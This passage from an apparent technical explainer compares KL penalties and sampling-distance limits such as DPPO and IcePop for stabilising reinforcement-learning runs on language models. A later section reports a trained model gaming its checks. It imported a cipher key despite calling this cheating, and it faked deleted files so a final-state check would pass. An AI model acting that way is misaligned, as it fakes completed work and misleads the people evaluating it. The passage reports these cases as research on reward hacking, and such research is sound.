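| 0.2 | 000, 111 or 222 in 97% of cases |
| 0.1 | 000 in 97% of cases |

The filtered model would give the six other correct sequences about 49% of the probability. Some policies of the same limited kind came much closer to that distribution. But one of them was correct only about 39% of the time, and a small β puts too much weight on correctness for training to produce it.

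The example is tiny, and Dymetman deliberately made the policy too weak for its task, so the numbers don't carry over to language models. The pattern does resemble results from several studies he cites, in which training on verifiable rewards raised the success rate on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts, sometimes below the base model's. NVIDIA's team kept a small KL penalty in ProRL because it slowed this loss of variety.

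Loss of variety can also stop learning, because a GRPO group whose responses all earn the same reward provides no reward gradient. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a catalogue of training failures, recommends other remedies for collapsing variety, including a direct bonus for variety, a lower learning rate, and a looser limit on how fast the probability of a response can rise.

### Runs that collapse

The strongest case for keeping the penalty comes from *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on a model with a trillion parameters. Training stayed stable with a KL penalty to the reference model, but without it, variety collapsed and the reward eventually crashed.

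"Zero" in the name refers to training that starts from a base model without supervised fine-tuning. NVIDIA's researchers had suggested that these are the models that can be trained without a KL penalty. The *Ring-Zero* result contradicts this, while Lambert's OLMo run supports it. The two runs differ greatly in scale and software, so the type of starting model may not determine whether a penalty is needed.

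Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, found a similar effect in very small models. He trained two-layer transformers to reverse sequences of two symbols, rewarding them only if the whole answer was right. The table shows GRPO's final error rates, averaged over 20 random seeds.

| Sequence length | With a KL penalty (β = 0.04) | Without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5% | 66.6% |
| 8 | 27.6% | 92.5% |
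| 9 | 30.0% | Above 95% |
| 10 | 50.4% | Above 95% |

This is not evidence for a fixed reference model, though, because the transformers started from random weights and had no pretrained model to stay close to. Kaddour's penalty measured distance from the policy that had generated the current batch. It kept the updated policy from moving too far from that earlier policy while the batch was reused for several rounds of updates.

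A penalty does not guarantee stability either. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) reports GRPO runs on medical questions in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model collapsed between steps 250 and 500, whether β was 0.01 or 0.05. The paper attributes the collapse to placing the KL term in the loss, which it says gives the term an expected gradient of zero. Tang and Munos's analysis supports this claim only for some estimators, and models with 3 and 3.8 billion parameters did not collapse under the same settings. The runs also used a single GPU and a batch size of 1, which makes gradients very noisy.

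### Limiting distance from the sampling policy

In the *Ring-Zero* run without a penalty, the program that generated responses and the program that updated the weights also assigned increasingly different probabilities to the same tokens. Large training systems use separate software for the two jobs, and small differences in rounding give slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. The samples may also come from a slightly older copy of the policy. Ivison and colleagues allowed a lag of up to four steps.

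Long tasks make this worse. Suppose the two programs differ by a random error of about 0.01 in the log-probability of each token. Over 65,536 tokens, the length of the longest response in the TMax runs, independent errors would typically add up to about 2.6, so the two programs' probabilities for the whole response would differ by a factor of about 13. Ivison and colleagues saw more instability once the model took more than ten turns in a task, and none in pilot runs with fewer than five turns.

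PPO and GRPO already limit movement away from the sampling policy. They compare a token's current probability with its probability when it was sampled, and block further change once the ratio leaves a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2. For very rare and very common tokens, this ratio is a poor measure of how much the policy has changed. DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimisation) instead estimates how much the whole distribution has changed. Ivison and colleagues used a version that takes the difference between the token's two probabilities as the estimate, and leaves the token out of the update if the difference exceeds 0.1.

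| Probability when sampled | Probability now | Ratio | Difference | Ratio limit (0.8 to 1.2) | DPPO limit (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.0009 | Exceeded | Within the limit |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | Within the limit | Exceeded |

The ratio limit blocks the change in the upper row, which barely affects what the model writes, but permits the one in the lower row, which makes the model choose a different token about a fifth of the time. DPPO permits the first change and blocks the second.

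Other recipes use related rules. Kimi K3 sets an allowed interval for the logarithm of the ratio, and GLM-5 uses a method called IcePop, which ignores tokens on which the two programs disagree too much.

There is fairly good evidence that such limits help. In the TMax runs, DPPO seemed to reduce collapse compared with GRPO. Sampling more responses per prompt and using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer also helped. According to the documentation of verl, an open-source training library, DPPO was more stable than GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and scored higher on AIME problems. Methods with no limit on distance from the sampling policy eventually collapsed.

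These limits can still fail. *Limite 1B* (2026) used DPPO with a limit of 0.15. In two of its three runs, the reward collapsed after the policy drifted too far from the one generating the samples, and the runs went back to earlier checkpoints, from updates 213 and 179. In *Ring-Zero*, IcePop only delayed a collapse until around step 2,700, while the paper's own method for handling the mismatch prevented it. One likely weakness of masking is that it removes only the masked token's own contribution to the update. Updates from other tokens can still change that token's probability, because all tokens share the same weights.

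These rules do little to limit reward hacking, because the sampling policy moves along with the policy in training. Their effect on drift is like that of resetting the reference policy every few steps. If each update can change a token's probability by up to 0.1, the token that opens an exploit could in principle go from almost never being sampled to almost always being sampled in about ten updates. Each batch would look safe, because the policy would always be close to the one that produced the samples.

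A more stable run can give the policy more time to find an exploit, so developers who drop the KL penalty have to rely on the quality of their checks.

### Checkable rewards can still be hacked

Ivison and colleagues looked through their 9-billion-parameter model's attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found two clear cases of hacking. In one, the model was supposed to break a cipher by analysing its behaviour but instead imported the key from the cipher's code. The model wrote in its reasoning that this was cheating and that it would fix it, but then noted that the instructions did not forbid it and submitted the solution anyway.

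In the other task, the model accidentally deleted the financial documents it was meant to process. It created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the summary by hand, reasoning that the evaluation probably checked only the final state.

Both attempts scored zero, so the benchmark's checks worked here. The model had trained without a KL penalty, and the TMax recipe includes no resets or weight averaging, but that doesn't show that any of these methods would have helped. The researchers describe only a light check of the trained model, with no matching check of the starting model or of a run with a penalty. If the starting model already took such shortcuts, a penalty would have done little to discourage them.

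The training tasks were a more serious weakness. Ivison and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to inspect all 14,601 of their original tasks. It flagged 76.4% for checks too weak to confirm that the work was complete, and another 10.9% for exposing the answer or the tests to the model being trained. Only 7.7% had no flagged problems. These classifications come from one model, and a weak check doesn't mean that the policy learned to exploit it. Still, they suggest that a "verifiable" reward can be far from correct.

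*What Broke & Why* describes a failure in which a policy trained with a weak KL penalty learned to produce repetitive nonsense. Its reward, which was shaped to give credit for more than the final result, stayed level or rose. *What Broke & Why* recommends a KL coefficient β of at least 0.005, a separate penalty for repetition, and a quality test that is independent of the reward.

Developers of the leading closed models rarely disclose whether they used a KL penalty, resets or weight averaging in training. Public reports of reward hacking by those models therefore provide little evidence about whether the methods work.

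A better check can remove the reward for an exploit that passes the current one, which a KL penalty can't do. Ivison and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to repair 12,440 of their tasks, by writing stricter checks or removing leaked answers, and dropped 1,036 others. They did not repeat the inspection on the repaired tasks, so it is unclear how many weak checks remain.
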